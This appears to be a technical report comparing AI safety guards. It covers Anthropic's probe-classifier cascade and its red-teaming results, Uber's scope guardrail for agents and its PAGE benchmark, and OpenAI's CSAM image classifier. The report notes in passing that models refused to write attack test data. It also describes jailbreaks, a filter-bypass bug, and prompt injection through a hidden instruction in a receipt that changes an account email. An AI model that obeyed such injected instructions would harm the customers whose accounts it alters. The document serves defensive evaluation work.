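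Training a probe to judge unfinished text is harder, because each label covers a whole exchange. If two conversations share the same innocent opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on that opening, since half of the examples that start with it are labelled "harmful".

Cunningham and colleagues avoided this in two steps. They averaged the probe's raw score over 16 tokens, so that one odd token could not trigger a flag. They also weighted the training error at each position t by

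w_t = exp(z_t) / (sum of exp(z) over all positions),

where z is the averaged raw score. If the opening scores −4 and a later passage scores 3, a token in that passage counts e⁷, or about 1,100, times as much as one in the opening. Training then barely penalises a low score on the innocent part. In a harmless conversation, a confident false alarm gets most of the weight, so training penalises it heavily.

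The probe let through roughly 1.4% of about 7,000 recorded attacks, nearly matching a classifier built on the much larger Claude Haiku 4.5. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests. Averaging the probe's and the classifier's scores worked better than using either alone, because their mistakes were less similar than those of two classifiers.

Anthropic also argues that internal activations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. The recorded attacks can't show whether this is true, because an attacker facing a probe would adapt to it. The test of the finished system is more relevant, though it covers the probe and classifier together.

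### The finished system

In the final design, a probe checks every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and escalates those above a threshold to a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5. The verdict on an escalated exchange uses both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

The probe therefore affects both which exchanges are escalated and the final verdict. Anthropic ran the system in shadow mode, recording its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them, from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic and the system flagged 0.05%, so about one in 110 escalated exchanges would have been refused.

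The table compares all four designs, with the cost of Anthropic's own version of the old pair of classifiers set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per million attempts | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
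| Cascade with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The compute saving is the strongest result. The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the exchange classifier and 8 times less than the first cascade. The second saving is consistent with the formula: if the probe adds no compute, the final system uses on average 0.055 of the large classifier's compute, compared with 0.43 for the first cascade, a ratio of about 8. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. That percentage would be higher for a main model that needs less compute.

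The refusal figures are good, but the improvement is smaller than Anthropic's headline claim of an 87% drop. That claim is based on comparing 0.05% with the 0.38% from January 2025, which was measured with a different constitution and a small sample. Compared with the old design in the table, the refusal rate fell by about a third, and the cascade without a probe refused even less often.

The 0.05% also counts every flag, right or wrong, so the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. Precision is unknown and could still be poor, because real attempts to build such weapons must be very rare.

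The evidence on robustness is the hardest to interpret. Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours. No attack answered all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. But one discovery is consistent with a true discovery rate of about 0.1 to 28 per million attempts, a range that includes the old design's 18.7.

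The three designs that read the whole exchange together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old design. A split this favourable would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, which is reasonable evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. However, Anthropic also changed the questions, the rewards and the protected model between rounds, which may explain some of the difference.

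One group of testers had found no universal jailbreak in the final system by January 2026, but one may still exist. The paid testers found none in the first cascade either, yet Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that outside experts later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### What an open-weight deployer can copy

Classifying the response together with its conversation is the easiest part of Anthropic's design to copy. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard already accept both, while HaloGuard 1.0 checks only requests. A cascade of open guards is also practical if the first guard's scores are spread out enough to set a useful escalation threshold.

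A probe requires access to the main model's activations. Deployers who run an open-weight main model have that access, but those who send requests to a hosted model normally don't. They can't get the same savings by running an open guard as a separate program, because the savings come from reusing the main model's computations. A probe is also specific to the exact model it was trained on, so it needs to be retested when that model is updated.

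Another risk is that probes do poorly on unfamiliar data. Fomin's classifiers, which also used activations, did much worse on datasets left out of their training. Anthropic's generated data covers one field in depth, so a deployer with a few thousand labelled prompts shouldn't expect the same results.

The refusal rate is low partly because that field is narrow. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* confirms that the model's filters target only CBRN weapons. Few ordinary conversations come close to that subject, whereas a guard against fraud, harassment or hacking has to separate harmful requests from many similar harmless ones.

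Anthropic's later products are consistent with this. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it tuned a broader set of safeguards conservatively and warned that they would sometimes catch harmless requests. It said only that they trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure is an upper limit, and a session can contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with 0.05% of requests. As of September 2026, Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists biology among the categories with few false positives, but not cybersecurity or general harms.

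The same document describes a way of handling flagged requests that any deployer with two models could copy. When a classifier blocks a request, the software can automatically retry it on another model, which Anthropic chooses according to the category of harm. A security engineer with a harmless question may then get a somewhat weaker answer instead of a refusal. This makes false alarms less disruptive, so the deployer can set a lower threshold for flagging requests. Retrying is safe only if the second model is less dangerous in that field or has suitable safeguards of its own.

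Most deployers could not red-team on this scale. Anthropic recruited hundreds of testers, offered rewards of up to $35,000 in later rounds and worked with two governments. Deployers using the same open-weight classifier could share the expense of testing it, but each would still have to test its own threshold, policy and surrounding software.

The software around the classifiers also needs testing, because a good classifier can't make up for a fault elsewhere. During the first red-teaming programme, one apparent universal jailbreak turned out to be a bug that sent users up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer. In a larger failure, which came to light in September 2026, Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats without its bioweapon filters. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a later review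 of those chats found no clearly concerning misuse. Even so, the filters could not have caught any misuse in those chats, and no benchmark of the classifiers would have revealed that they were off.

Anthropic's robustness figures don't transfer to an open guard, even one with the same design. Most attackers in Anthropic's tests had to send each attempt through its service and could not see the classifiers' scores. The government testers, who could see the scores, found more serious weaknesses. Anyone who downloads an open guard has both the scores and the weights. Keeping the classifiers closed denies attackers that advantage, but also prevents independent researchers from repeating the tests offline or checking the 0.05% figure.

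## How Uber chose a guard under a 100-millisecond limit

Uber uses an open-weight model on its own servers to check customers' messages to its AI agents and the agents' replies. The model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a general language model from Alibaba's Qwen team rather than a purpose-built guard. In October 2026 the company's engineers described how they chose it in *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026), which includes results for the models they rejected.

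One guard has to serve many agents. *Solving the Identity Crisis for AI Agents* (Mathew, Borole and Huang, 2026) describes an internal platform that Uber built in early 2025, where its teams build and run their own agents.

### Enforcing what an agent is for

Uber's guard checks whether a message falls within the agent's job, whereas most of the guards described so far check for harm. A customer who asks a ride-booking assistant for medical advice has done nothing wrong, but a bad answer could hurt the customer and embarrass the company. Pal and colleagues use the term "functional boundary" for the line between requests an agent should handle and requests it should turn away. Attacks always fall outside this boundary, and each agent's owner decides whether harmless off-topic requests do too.

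Telling the agent to stay on topic is simpler, but it often fails. *OffTopicEval* (Lei, Gumma and colleagues, 2025) gave language models written roles with lists of allowed and forbidden behaviour, then asked them general-knowledge questions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 refused 70% of the plainly off-topic questions, but only 4% after another model had reworded them to look like part of the agent's job. A 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model refused 82% of the plain questions and 24% of the reworded ones, and it also refused 15% of the questions it should have answered.

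Nobody can list every request an agent might receive, so Uber's guard works from descriptions of intents, such as "asks about the status of a refund", which apply whatever words the customer uses. An allowlist describes what the agent may handle, and the guard blocks everything else, including any unusual but proper request the list leaves out. A blocklist describes what the agent must refuse, and the guard allows everything else, so a gap in the list lets something bad through.

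To draft an allowlist, Uber has a language model read the agent's code, instructions, tools, data sources and product requirements, then describe the requests the agent was built to handle. The first blocklist comes from known types of attack and off-topic request. An intent that appears on both lists gives the guard conflicting evidence, so the team keeps it on only one.

In each exchange, the guard checks the customer's message before the agent starts work and the agent's final reply before the customer sees it. Each check uses a separate list.

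### Four ways to build the check

Pal and colleagues considered four designs. The fastest turns each message into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares it with stored examples of allowed and blocked messages. It needs a maintained collection of examples and a tuned threshold for every agent, and it performs poorly on requests unlike the examples. A second design trains a classifier on the agents' lists. It works well for the agents in its training data but less well for new agents or those whose job has changed.

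The third design gives a language model the lists and the message, and the model answers "allow" or "block". In the fourth, a cascade, the embedding search handles the clear cases and passes the rest to the language model.

Uber chose the language model alone because it was easier to maintain than the cascade. Pal and colleagues rated the two designs equally on speed, accuracy and performance on new agents, but the cascade needs two systems, while the language model needs only new lists when a team launches an agent. They published ratings such as "high" and "medium" for the four designs but no measurements, so outsiders can't check how close the choice was.

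Uber's published comparison of models also includes no dedicated guard. Shieldstral would have been a natural candidate because it is small and reads a written policy, but Mistral released it only two months before the paper came out.

### Why hosted models missed the limit

Every exchange needs two calls to the guard. The agent can't start until the first check passes, and the customer can't see the reply until the second one does. Uber wanted the guard to use only a small fraction of the application's response time, and set a limit of 100 ms for 90% of calls (p90).

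Uber first tried models from OpenAI and Anthropic as well as open-weight ones. The hosted models could not consistently meet the limit because each request had to travel to the provider's servers and wait to be processed. Pal and colleagues don't report the delays they measured, so a deployer with a looser limit can't tell from the paper whether a hosted model would be fast enough.

Because Uber ran the guard itself, it could tailor the software to the guard's unusual workload. The guard outputs a single token, so it spends nearly all its time processing input. About 93% of that input is the same from call to call, because the instructions and lists don't change, and the server can store the results for that part and reuse them. In a 1,000-token input, that leaves about 70 new tokens to process.

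Qwen3-30B-A3B also helps because it is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router picks a few of many small networks to process each token. It uses only about 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters at a time, so it runs at something like the speed of a much smaller model. The server still has to hold all 30 billion in memory, which takes about 30 GB at eight bits each.

Finally, Uber caps the guard's input at 4,096 tokens. In a sample of 23,738 production prompts, 2.1% were longer, and the software rejects these before they reach the graphics processor. This keeps a few very long prompts from delaying other requests, but the paper does not specify what happens to the rejected messages. If they go to the agent unchecked, anyone can avoid the guard by sending a message that exceeds the cap. If the customer gets a refusal, the cap blocks more messages than the guard blocks by mistake,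 since Uber puts the guard's false-block rate below 1%.

In a load test on one accelerator, Uber sent the guard between 5 and 50 requests a second. The median delay was 19 to 25 ms and the p90 delay was 57 to 61 ms, both well inside the limit. The slowest 1% of calls took at least 77 ms at the lightest load and 104 ms at the heaviest. These times exclude the network and the rest of the application, so a customer's wait would be somewhat longer.

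### The models Uber compared

Uber ran five open-weight models on the same five sets of requests to one of its agents. Three sets contained legitimate requests, and the other two contained off-topic requests and attacks. The table gives the share of requests each model approved, so high figures are good in the first three rows and bad in the next two.

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | Qwen3-VL-30B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B |
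|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, most frequent | 100% | 99% | 92% | 84% | 49% |
| Legitimate, random sample | 99% | 96% | 93% | 83% | 67% |
| Legitimate, extensive set | 99% | 96% | 85% | 77% | 53% |
| Off-topic, generic | 5% | 1% | 0% | 0.5% | 5% |
| Attacks, generic | 15% | 7% | 7% | 12% | 11% |
| Median delay | 95 ms | 150 ms | 170 ms | 168 ms | 81 ms |

The model Uber chose let through more attacks than any of the others. Uber picked it because it hardly ever blocked a legitimate request and was faster than every model except the smallest. Qwen2.5-3B met the 100-millisecond limit on this measure and stopped more attacks, but it would have blocked between a third and a half of Uber's customers.

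The attack row covers only generic attacks. Pal and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-3B approved 18% of a set of targeted attacks, but they don't give a figure for the model they deployed or the size of any of the sets.

The delay row is hard to compare with Uber's limit because it gives medians and the limit is a p90. The chosen model's median was 95 ms, so it would meet the limit only if four fifths of the slower half of its calls finished within 100 ms. The load test settles whether it does, but Uber ran that test on newer serving software. Pal and colleagues credit the software with cutting the delay by about 30%, which would bring 95 ms down only as far as 67 ms, so the two tests must have differed in other ways.

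They report no such retest for the models they rejected. This matters mainly for Qwen3-VL-30B, which also reads images, because it matched Qwen3-8B in letting through 7% of attacks, blocked fewer legitimate requests and was faster. If the new conditions sped it up as much as they did the chosen model, its median latency would fall from 150 ms to 40 ms or less. The comparison may also have been slightly unfair to it, since the table marks the chosen model and Qwen3-8B, but not Qwen3-VL-30B, as running in a compact 8-bit format. A deployer repeating this exercise should optimise the serving software before comparing models.

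### Weighing a missed attack against a blocked customer

Suppose a million requests reach the agent and 1,000 of them are attacks. Using the random sample for legitimate traffic, the chosen model and Qwen3-8B would make these mistakes:

| | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-8B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks let through, of 1,000 | 150 | 70 | 80 fewer |
| Legitimate requests blocked, of 999,000 | 9,990 | 69,930 | 59,940 more |

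Qwen3-8B would stop 80 more attacks but block 59,940 more legitimate requests, or about 750 for each extra attack stopped. It is therefore the better choice only if a missed attack costs at least about 750 times as much as a false block. If a false block costs the company ten cents in support time and lost goodwill, the break-even cost of a missed attack is about $75. An attack that gets the agent to reveal its instructions might cost less than that, while one that obtains a $200 refund would cost more.

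The answer depends heavily on how common attacks are. Write b for the base rate, and take the differences between the two models from the table: 6 points in the false-positive rate and 8 points in recall. Qwen3-8B is the cheaper choice when

cost of a miss / cost of a false block > (1 − b) / b × 0.06 / 0.08.

| Share of traffic that is an attack | Break-even cost of a miss, in false blocks |
|---|---|
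| 0.01% | 7,499 |
| 0.1% | 749 |
| 1% | 74 |
| 10% | 7 |

An agent that is rarely attacked should therefore use the lenient model, but might do better with the strict one during a wave of attacks. Precision would still be low when attacks are rare. At a base rate of 0.1%, only about 8% of the chosen model's blocks would be attacks, compared with 1.3% for Qwen3-8B.

*Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* gives the same rule as a picture. Plot each guard as a point, with its false-positive rate on the horizontal axis and its recall on the vertical one. All points with the same expected cost then lie on a straight line, which *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* calls an iso-performance line. Its slope is

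(1 − b) × cost of a false block / (b × cost of a miss).

The line from the chosen model to Qwen3-8B has a slope of 0.08 / 0.06, or 1.33. If the iso-performance lines are steeper than that, the chosen model has the lower expected loss. If attacks make up 0.1% of traffic and a miss is 100 times as bad as a false block, the iso-performance lines have a slope of about 10, which clearly favours the chosen model.

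The picture also shows that the real alternative to the chosen model was Qwen3-VL-30B, not Qwen3-8B. Only its delay ruled it out. It has the same recall as Qwen3-8B and a lower false-positive rate, so it would catch as many attacks with fewer false blocks, however common attacks are. Compared with the chosen model, it would stop the same 80 extra attacks as Qwen3-8B for 29,970 extra false blocks. That puts the break-even ratio at about 375 false blocks per extra attack stopped, half the ratio for Qwen3-8B.

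These ratios are rough. Because the percentages in Uber's table are rounded, the ratio of 749 could be anything from about 550 to 1,000. Using the extensive set of legitimate requests instead of the random sample raises it to about 1,750. The calculation also leaves out off-topic requests, which Qwen3-8B handles better. If 20,000 of the million requests were off-topic, the chosen model would answer 1,000 of them and Qwen3-8B none.

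It also treats every attack as a single attempt, though people who fail usually try again. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would get past the chosen model 80% of the time and past Qwen3-8B 52% of the time. With thirty attempts, the figures would be 99% and 89%. Real attempts resemble one another, so these figures are too high, but neither model would stop a persistent attacker on its own. Airbnb addresses this by acting against repeat offenders as well as judging each message, according to the abstract of the QCon San Francisco talk *How Airbnb Guardrailed Its AI Customer Support Agent* (2026).

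Before switching to a stricter model, a deployer could try adjusting the threshold of the lenient one, using the probability of its one-token verdict as the score. Pal and colleagues report only one operating point for each model, so it is unclear whether the chosen model could reach 93% recall while blocking fewer legitimate requests than Qwen3-8B.

### Testing the allowlist

To measure what the lists contribute, Pal and colleagues built and released a benchmark called PAGE (Persona-Aware Guardrail Evaluation). It has 2,180 messages to and from four imaginary agents, which handle office work, Slack messages, banking and travel. The team took these four settings from AgentDojo, but not its tools or injection attacks. They used Claude Opus 4.8 to write many of the legitimate and off-topic messages. The model refused to write attacks, so they generated most of those from templates with slots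 for names, addresses and sums of money.

The hardest off-topic messages to detect are legitimate requests meant for a different agent. "Move 200 euros to my savings account" is a valid request for the banking agent but out of scope for the travel agent, and its tone doesn't show that it is off-topic.

The main results cover 2,000 messages, 996 of which the guard should block. In the first row, the model received only a general description of the agent.

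| What the guard receives | Accuracy | Attacks caught | Off-topic caught | Legitimate blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 85.7% | 92.6% | 57.3% | 3.7% |
| Allowlist | 93.2% | 96.8% | 83.3% | 3.7% |
| Refined allowlist | 95.9% | 97.0% | 93.5% | 3.6% |
| Blocklist | 71.2% | 87.2% | 14.5% | 8.7% |
| Refined allowlist and blocklist | 94.9% | 99.2% | 96.8% | 8.2% |

The blocklist fails on off-topic requests because nobody can list everything an agent isn't meant to do. It does fairly well on attacks, but so does the general description. Nearly all of the allowlist's advantage comes from harmless, fluent requests that fall outside the agent's purpose.

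Adding a blocklist to the refined allowlist cut misses from 47 to 20 but raised false blocks from 36 to 82. Pal and colleagues conclude that the blocklist doesn't help, because accuracy drops by a point. But accuracy treats a miss and a false block as equally bad, and half the messages in the test deserved blocking. By the formula above, if 0.1% of traffic should be blocked, the combination is worth using when a miss does more harm than about 1,700 false blocks. If 10% should be blocked, that number falls to about 15. Their conclusion is therefore sound for an agent with mostly legitimate traffic but doubtful for one with many off-topic visitors. In its live service, Uber does keep a blocklist of attack patterns shared by all its agents, so that a pattern found on one can be added for the rest at once.

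The team refined the allowlist by studying the messages that the guard had misjudged on PAGE and rewording the list to fix those errors. Misses fell from 99 to 47 when the team scored the new list on the same messages, but some of that gain could have come from wording that fits only those messages.

Pal and colleagues tested for this by splitting PAGE in two. The original list scored 92.4% on the first half. They revised it using the errors from that half, and the revised list scored 96.0% on the second half, which they had not used for the revision. When they split PAGE into thirds and revised the list twice, accuracy rose from 91.9% to 96.1% and then to 96.7%.

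The first revision clearly improved results on new messages, but by about 2 points rather than the 3.6 these figures suggest, because each list was scored on different messages. The original list averaged 93.2% over the whole benchmark, so it must have scored about 94.0% on the second half, the same messages used to score the revision. It is less clear that the second revision helped. It lowered the miss rate from 5.1% to 2.7% but raised false blocks from 2.7% to 3.9%, and with fewer than 700 messages in each third, changes of that size could be due to chance.

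The held-out half of PAGE resembles the other half because the same templates produced the attacks in both. The labels come from the same allowlist that the guard reads, so they agree with the policy by design. The benchmark therefore measures how well the model applies a correctly written policy. It can't measure how often a real allowlist omits something customers legitimately want.

The guard's accuracy also varied between agents, which the averages don't show. With the refined list, it blocked 6.4% of legitimate banking messages but 0.8% of travel ones, and it caught 85.6% of off-topic Slack messages compared with 98.4% for banking.

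The table leaves out 180 messages that combine a legitimate request with an off-topic or malicious one. The guard blocked 92% of them. Blocking is right when a booking request comes with an attempt to steal data, but a customer who adds an off-topic question to a legitimate request would get no answer to either. If these messages are counted as legitimate, the false-block rate rises from 3.6% to 17.1%.

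### How live traffic revises the list

Uber finds gaps in its allowlists by testing guards on live customer requests. Each new agent's guard starts in shadow mode, where it classifies requests but blocks nothing. If the guard would have blocked a legitimate request because the allowlist doesn't cover it, the team adds it to the list before any customer is affected.

To change the list later, a developer edits a copy. The draft has to pass tests on three collections of messages: clear-cut cases that no version should get wrong, attacks and difficult borderline cases, and samples of live traffic. After a human reviewer approves it, the draft runs in shadow mode beside the live version, and the team examines the messages on which the two disagree. The draft then blocks requests for part of the traffic before it fully replaces the live version. If something goes wrong at any stage, the previous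 version stays in place or is restored.

Because a disagreement between two versions doesn't show which one is wrong, Uber estimates real error rates by having a stronger model label samples of live traffic without access to the guard's verdicts. Reviewers then settle the cases where the model and the guard disagree, along with a sample of those where they agree. Astroware's review of HaloGuard lacked that last step.

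Another model groups the confirmed errors and suggests changes to the draft, but it can't alter labels or approve its own suggestions. Uber tests each change on different messages from those that prompted it, and keeps near-duplicates and attacks from the same campaign in the same set. It also limits how many samples can come from one source, which makes it harder for someone to shift the boundary by sending the same borderline request thousands of times.

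Other companies use shadow runs for the same purpose. According to QCon San Francisco's abstract, a shadow run at Airbnb showed before launch that a guard configuration would have blocked too many legitimate messages. But because shadow mode never blocks anything, it can't show how a customer or an agent would react to a block, such as by taking the detours that led to successful attacks in Ray's runs.

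The lists change in this way while the model's weights stay fixed. All this checking takes time, and a new attack keeps working until a revised list goes live. For emergencies, Airbnb orders its responses by speed. It can first add a keyword rule, which can work well for a week even if it is too crude to keep permanently. It can then change the instructions given to a language model, and finally retrain a classifier.

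### Production figures

Pal and colleagues report that the live guard had a false-block rate under 1% and a false-allow rate under 2% across a range of agents, and that it stayed within the 100-millisecond limit. They give no counts, time period or breakdown by agent.

The false-allow rate is also ambiguous. If it is the share of attacks and off-topic requests that got through, as on PAGE, the live guard does better than its 4.7% there and much better than in the selection test, where it approved 15% of attacks. That is plausible if most unwanted live traffic is easy to recognise. If it is the share of approved requests that the guard should have blocked, 2% is unimpressive when attacks are rare. If one request in a thousand were an attack and none were off-topic, a guard that approved everything would have a rate of 0.1%.

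The team also had six language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, attack the guard over several turns. Some were given only its general design, some were also told which exact model it used and how its input was structured, and some were given the exact text of the allowlist. The guard blocked over 85% of attacks from the strongest attacker with the full allowlist, and at least 90% in every other case. Telling attackers which open-weight model Uber used did not help them.

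That last result should partly reassure anyone worried about building on public weights. The attacking models refused to cooperate on between 17% and 71% of first attempts, so a willing attacker might do better. Pal and colleagues also don't describe using a downloaded copy of the model to search for weaknesses offline. Uber's lists are private, but customers have a good idea of what a support agent is for and could write a rough version themselves.

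### Attacks the guard doesn't see

The guard reads only the customer's message and the agent's final reply. Pal and colleagues therefore exclude several threats from their claims: instructions hidden in documents or web pages that the agent reads, tampered tools or memory, and unauthorised actions the agent takes before it replies. For example, a customer might send a support agent a receipt containing a hidden instruction to change the account's email address. The guard would approve the request to read the receipt and the reply summarising it, since both are in scope, but the agent would have changed the address before replying.

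They also exclude attacks spread over several turns, and plan a later version that evaluates each message in the context of the conversation. Airbnb removes blocked messages from the conversation history so they can't influence the agent's later replies.

Uber has other systems for some of this. Uber's *ADR*, an open-source release, records tool use by agents, including customer-facing support agents, and passes suspicious sessions from a quick first check to a more thorough one. The release doesn't include the component that stops unsafe actions before they happen. According to a machine-written summary in French, Le Fil IA's *Le framework de sécurité IA d'Uber encadre les agents autonomes* (2026), in November 2026 Uber also described a wider framework that checks proposed actions against each agent's permitted intents.

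Google sells a check at the point that Persona Guardrail skips, just before a tool call runs. Its semantic governance policies, available as a preview, have a language model compare each call with the company's written rules and the user's request, and block it if it fails either test. Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) gives the example of a finance agent that reads a planning document containing a hidden instruction to delete some drafts. The check blocks the deletion because the user never requested it. Google warns that the verdicts may vary and recommends a dry run, its name for shadow mode, before enforcement. The check also skips streamed responses, so a deployer has to hold back each response until it is complete.

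## How OpenAI measured a child-safety image classifier on live traffic

Uber published its guard's live error rates without counts or dates. In November 2026 OpenAI gave a fuller account of a classifier that looks for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in images. The classifier isn't open-weight. Approved organisations send images to OpenAI's API for free and get scores back, and the launch announcements mention no downloadable weights. Its model card (OpenAI, 2026) is still a useful example for developers of open guards. A model card describes how a developer built and tested a model, what the model is for and where it fails.

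No developer had previously published a model card for a CSAM classifier, according to ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026). In *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (2026), François, Mitchell and colleagues had attributed this to a "tragedy of first movers": evaluation is difficult, the law restricts who may handle the material, and nobody wants to publish first.

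Possessing child sexual abuse images is a crime in most countries, as Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*. A deployer therefore can't assemble a private test set, as it could for fraud or harassment, and has to rely on the figures in the developer's model card and on what its own reviewers find.

### The offline evaluation

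Platforms usually begin with hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of images that investigators have verified. The classifier is meant to find new images, which have no fingerprint to match. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which runs the US reporting hub, helped OpenAI train and evaluate the classifier on access-controlled data from past cases.

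An offline evaluation uses images held back from training. Because they are all labelled, the developer can calculate recall and precision at any threshold and for each group of children. OpenAI did this separately for photographic and AI-generated images, and by estimated age, race and sex. ROOST notes that the card reports weaker results for the youngest children and for some demographic groups.

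The largest gap that Rodriguez and colleagues discuss is by race. The classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. Its miss rate for images of Black children was therefore two and a half to four times the rate for the other groups. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the 61.3% came from only 31 images, sampling error would give a range of about 44% to 76%, still below the 84.5% for the next group.

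An overall average can hide a gap like this. If recall were 61.3% on a tenth of the test images and 87% on the rest, overall recall would be 84.4%, which looks fine. Lowering the threshold for everyone would add false alarms in every group. A deployer can't lower it only for the affected children, because uploads don't come with reliable labels for race.

### The online evaluation

OpenAI then estimated how the classifier would perform on user-uploaded images. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), it would flag 48% fewer images than OpenAI's existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones, and its flags would be about twice as likely to be correct.

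The last of those results follows from the other two. If the number of correct flags stays the same and the total falls to 52% of what it was, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or 1.92. The announcement gives the ratio of the two precisions but neither value, and very different pairs of values fit that ratio. Each row below assumes that the old tool raised 1,000 flags and that the new one found the same number of abusive images with 520.

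| Correct flags | Old precision | New precision | False alarms, old | False alarms, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2% | 3.8% | 980 | 500 |
| 100 | 10% | 19.2% | 900 | 420 |
| 400 | 40% | 76.9% | 600 | 120 |

The old tool's precision on these uploads can't have been much above 52%, because the smaller set of flags still had to contain nearly all the correct ones. UA.News' *OpenAI unveils tool to detect child sexual abuse material* reports the 48% as a drop in false flags instead of all flags. The distinction matters because false alarms fall by 49% in the table's first row and by 80% in its last.

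According to the card, precision on live traffic can be very different from precision on a held-out test set, mostly because abusive images are much rarer in live uploads. Hash matching widens the difference by removing known material before the classifier runs. Live traffic may also contain kinds of harmless images that nobody thought to include in the test set.

### Three partners and three different measures

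Three outside companies tried the classifier before launch. Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as novel CSAM. El Observador's *OpenAI lanza una herramienta gratuita para detectar material de abuso infantil* reports that these were production images, which makes this the most informative published figure on live precision. But it covers only the highest scores on one company's traffic. A platform that also reviews medium scores, or has less abuse material in its traffic, should expect a lower figure. However, fal counted only novel material, so if some of the flagged images were already known to investigators, the share of correct flags was higher than 72%.

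The video-making service invideo AI reported that one in four flagged cases led to a ban. That rate depends on the company's rules for banning people as well as on whether the flags were right, so it doesn't measure precision. SafetyKit, which sells moderation software, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations. This recall figure is hard to judge without the corresponding false-positive rate.

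These numbers cannot be averaged or ranked against each other. A developer running such a trial could ask every partner to record how many images the classifier scored, how many it flagged at an agreed threshold, and how many of those flags the reviewers confirmed.

### Why nobody knows the live recall

Reviewers look at flagged images, so a deployer can count correct flags and false alarms. Calculating recall also requires the number of abusive images the classifier missed, but almost nobody reviews unflagged images.

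Reviewing a random sample of unflagged images is an impractical way to measure a classifier's recall when the harm is rare. Suppose users upload 10 million images, 100 of them abusive, and the classifier catches 90. The ten misses are scattered among nearly 10 million unflagged images, so a reviewer who checked 100,000 of those at random would most likely find none of them. That result would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with up to about 300 misses, so recall could be anywhere from 23% to 100%. Ruling out more than ten misses would require reviewing between 2 and 3 million images, nearly all of them harmless private pictures.

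Sampling by score makes better use of reviewers' time. If 20,000 images scored just below the threshold, the deployer could review 2,000 of them and count each miss as ten. Finding three misses would suggest about 30 in that band and a recall of 75%. Because this estimate rests on only three misses, the true number could be anywhere from 6 to 88. The deployer also would not have checked the images that the classifier confidently scored as harmless.

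OpenAI says the new classifier finds "roughly the same number" as the old one, which measures its performance only relative to the old tool. This comparison doesn't require reviewing images that neither tool flagged, but it also can't detect abuse that both miss. If the old tool was just as weak on images of Black children, the online comparison would not show the problem. Only the offline test, with its known labels, could reveal the gap.

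Developers can measure recall properly when they control the whole test. For its *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026), OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to break its rules, across all its safety categories, and had an automated grader judge every image, flagged or not. The grader found 685 violations. The check on images caught 598 of them (87.3%), the check on prompts caught 529 (77.2%), and at least one of the two caught 658 (96.1%). OpenAI states that these prompts don't represent production traffic, so the 96.1% doesn't measure recall on live traffic.

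That card also shows that the share of safe outputs doesn't always reveal a change in recall. In the product's "thinking" mode, 99.2% of outputs were safe, slightly more than the 99.1% in ordinary mode, because the model produced far fewer violations in the first place. The two checks together caught only 87.5% of the violations in thinking mode.

The same counts allow a test of another way to estimate live recall, which ecologists use to count animals. Take two detectors that work independently. If the first finds m items, the second finds n, and both find k of the same ones, the total is about

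m × n / k.

In the ordinary mode, both checks caught 469 violations, so the formula gives 598 × 529 / 469 = 675, close to the grader's 685. In thinking mode, it gives 458, compared with the grader's 464. The method worked here because one check used text and the other used images, so their mistakes were mostly unrelated. Two image classifiers trained on similar data would tend to miss the same images, so the formula would underestimate the total and overstate recall. For uploads, user reports might serve as the second detector, although people report only what they see.

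A platform authorised to do so could also use hash matching as a partial check, by running the classifier on uploads that match known images and counting how many it flags. This measures recall on real traffic without anyone viewing new material, but the known images may have been in the training data.

Public statistics don't fill the gap. ROOST warns that hotline figures reflect how much organisations detect and report, so they may rise as better tools spread even if abuse does not. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, which covers misbehaving AI models, similarly acknowledges that live measurements depend on what the company's monitors can detect, and that rare failures may take prolonged observation to find.

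### Choosing a version and reviewing its flags

The card describes how OpenAI selected the launch classifier. The published comparison with the old tool illustrates a sound way to choose between any two versions, which is to compare them at the same number of abusive images found and prefer the one with fewer flags. This avoids having to decide how many false alarms a miss is worth, a decision that Uber's figures required. The comparison should be repeated within each group, because a new version could find the same total while finding fewer images of the children the old version missed most often.

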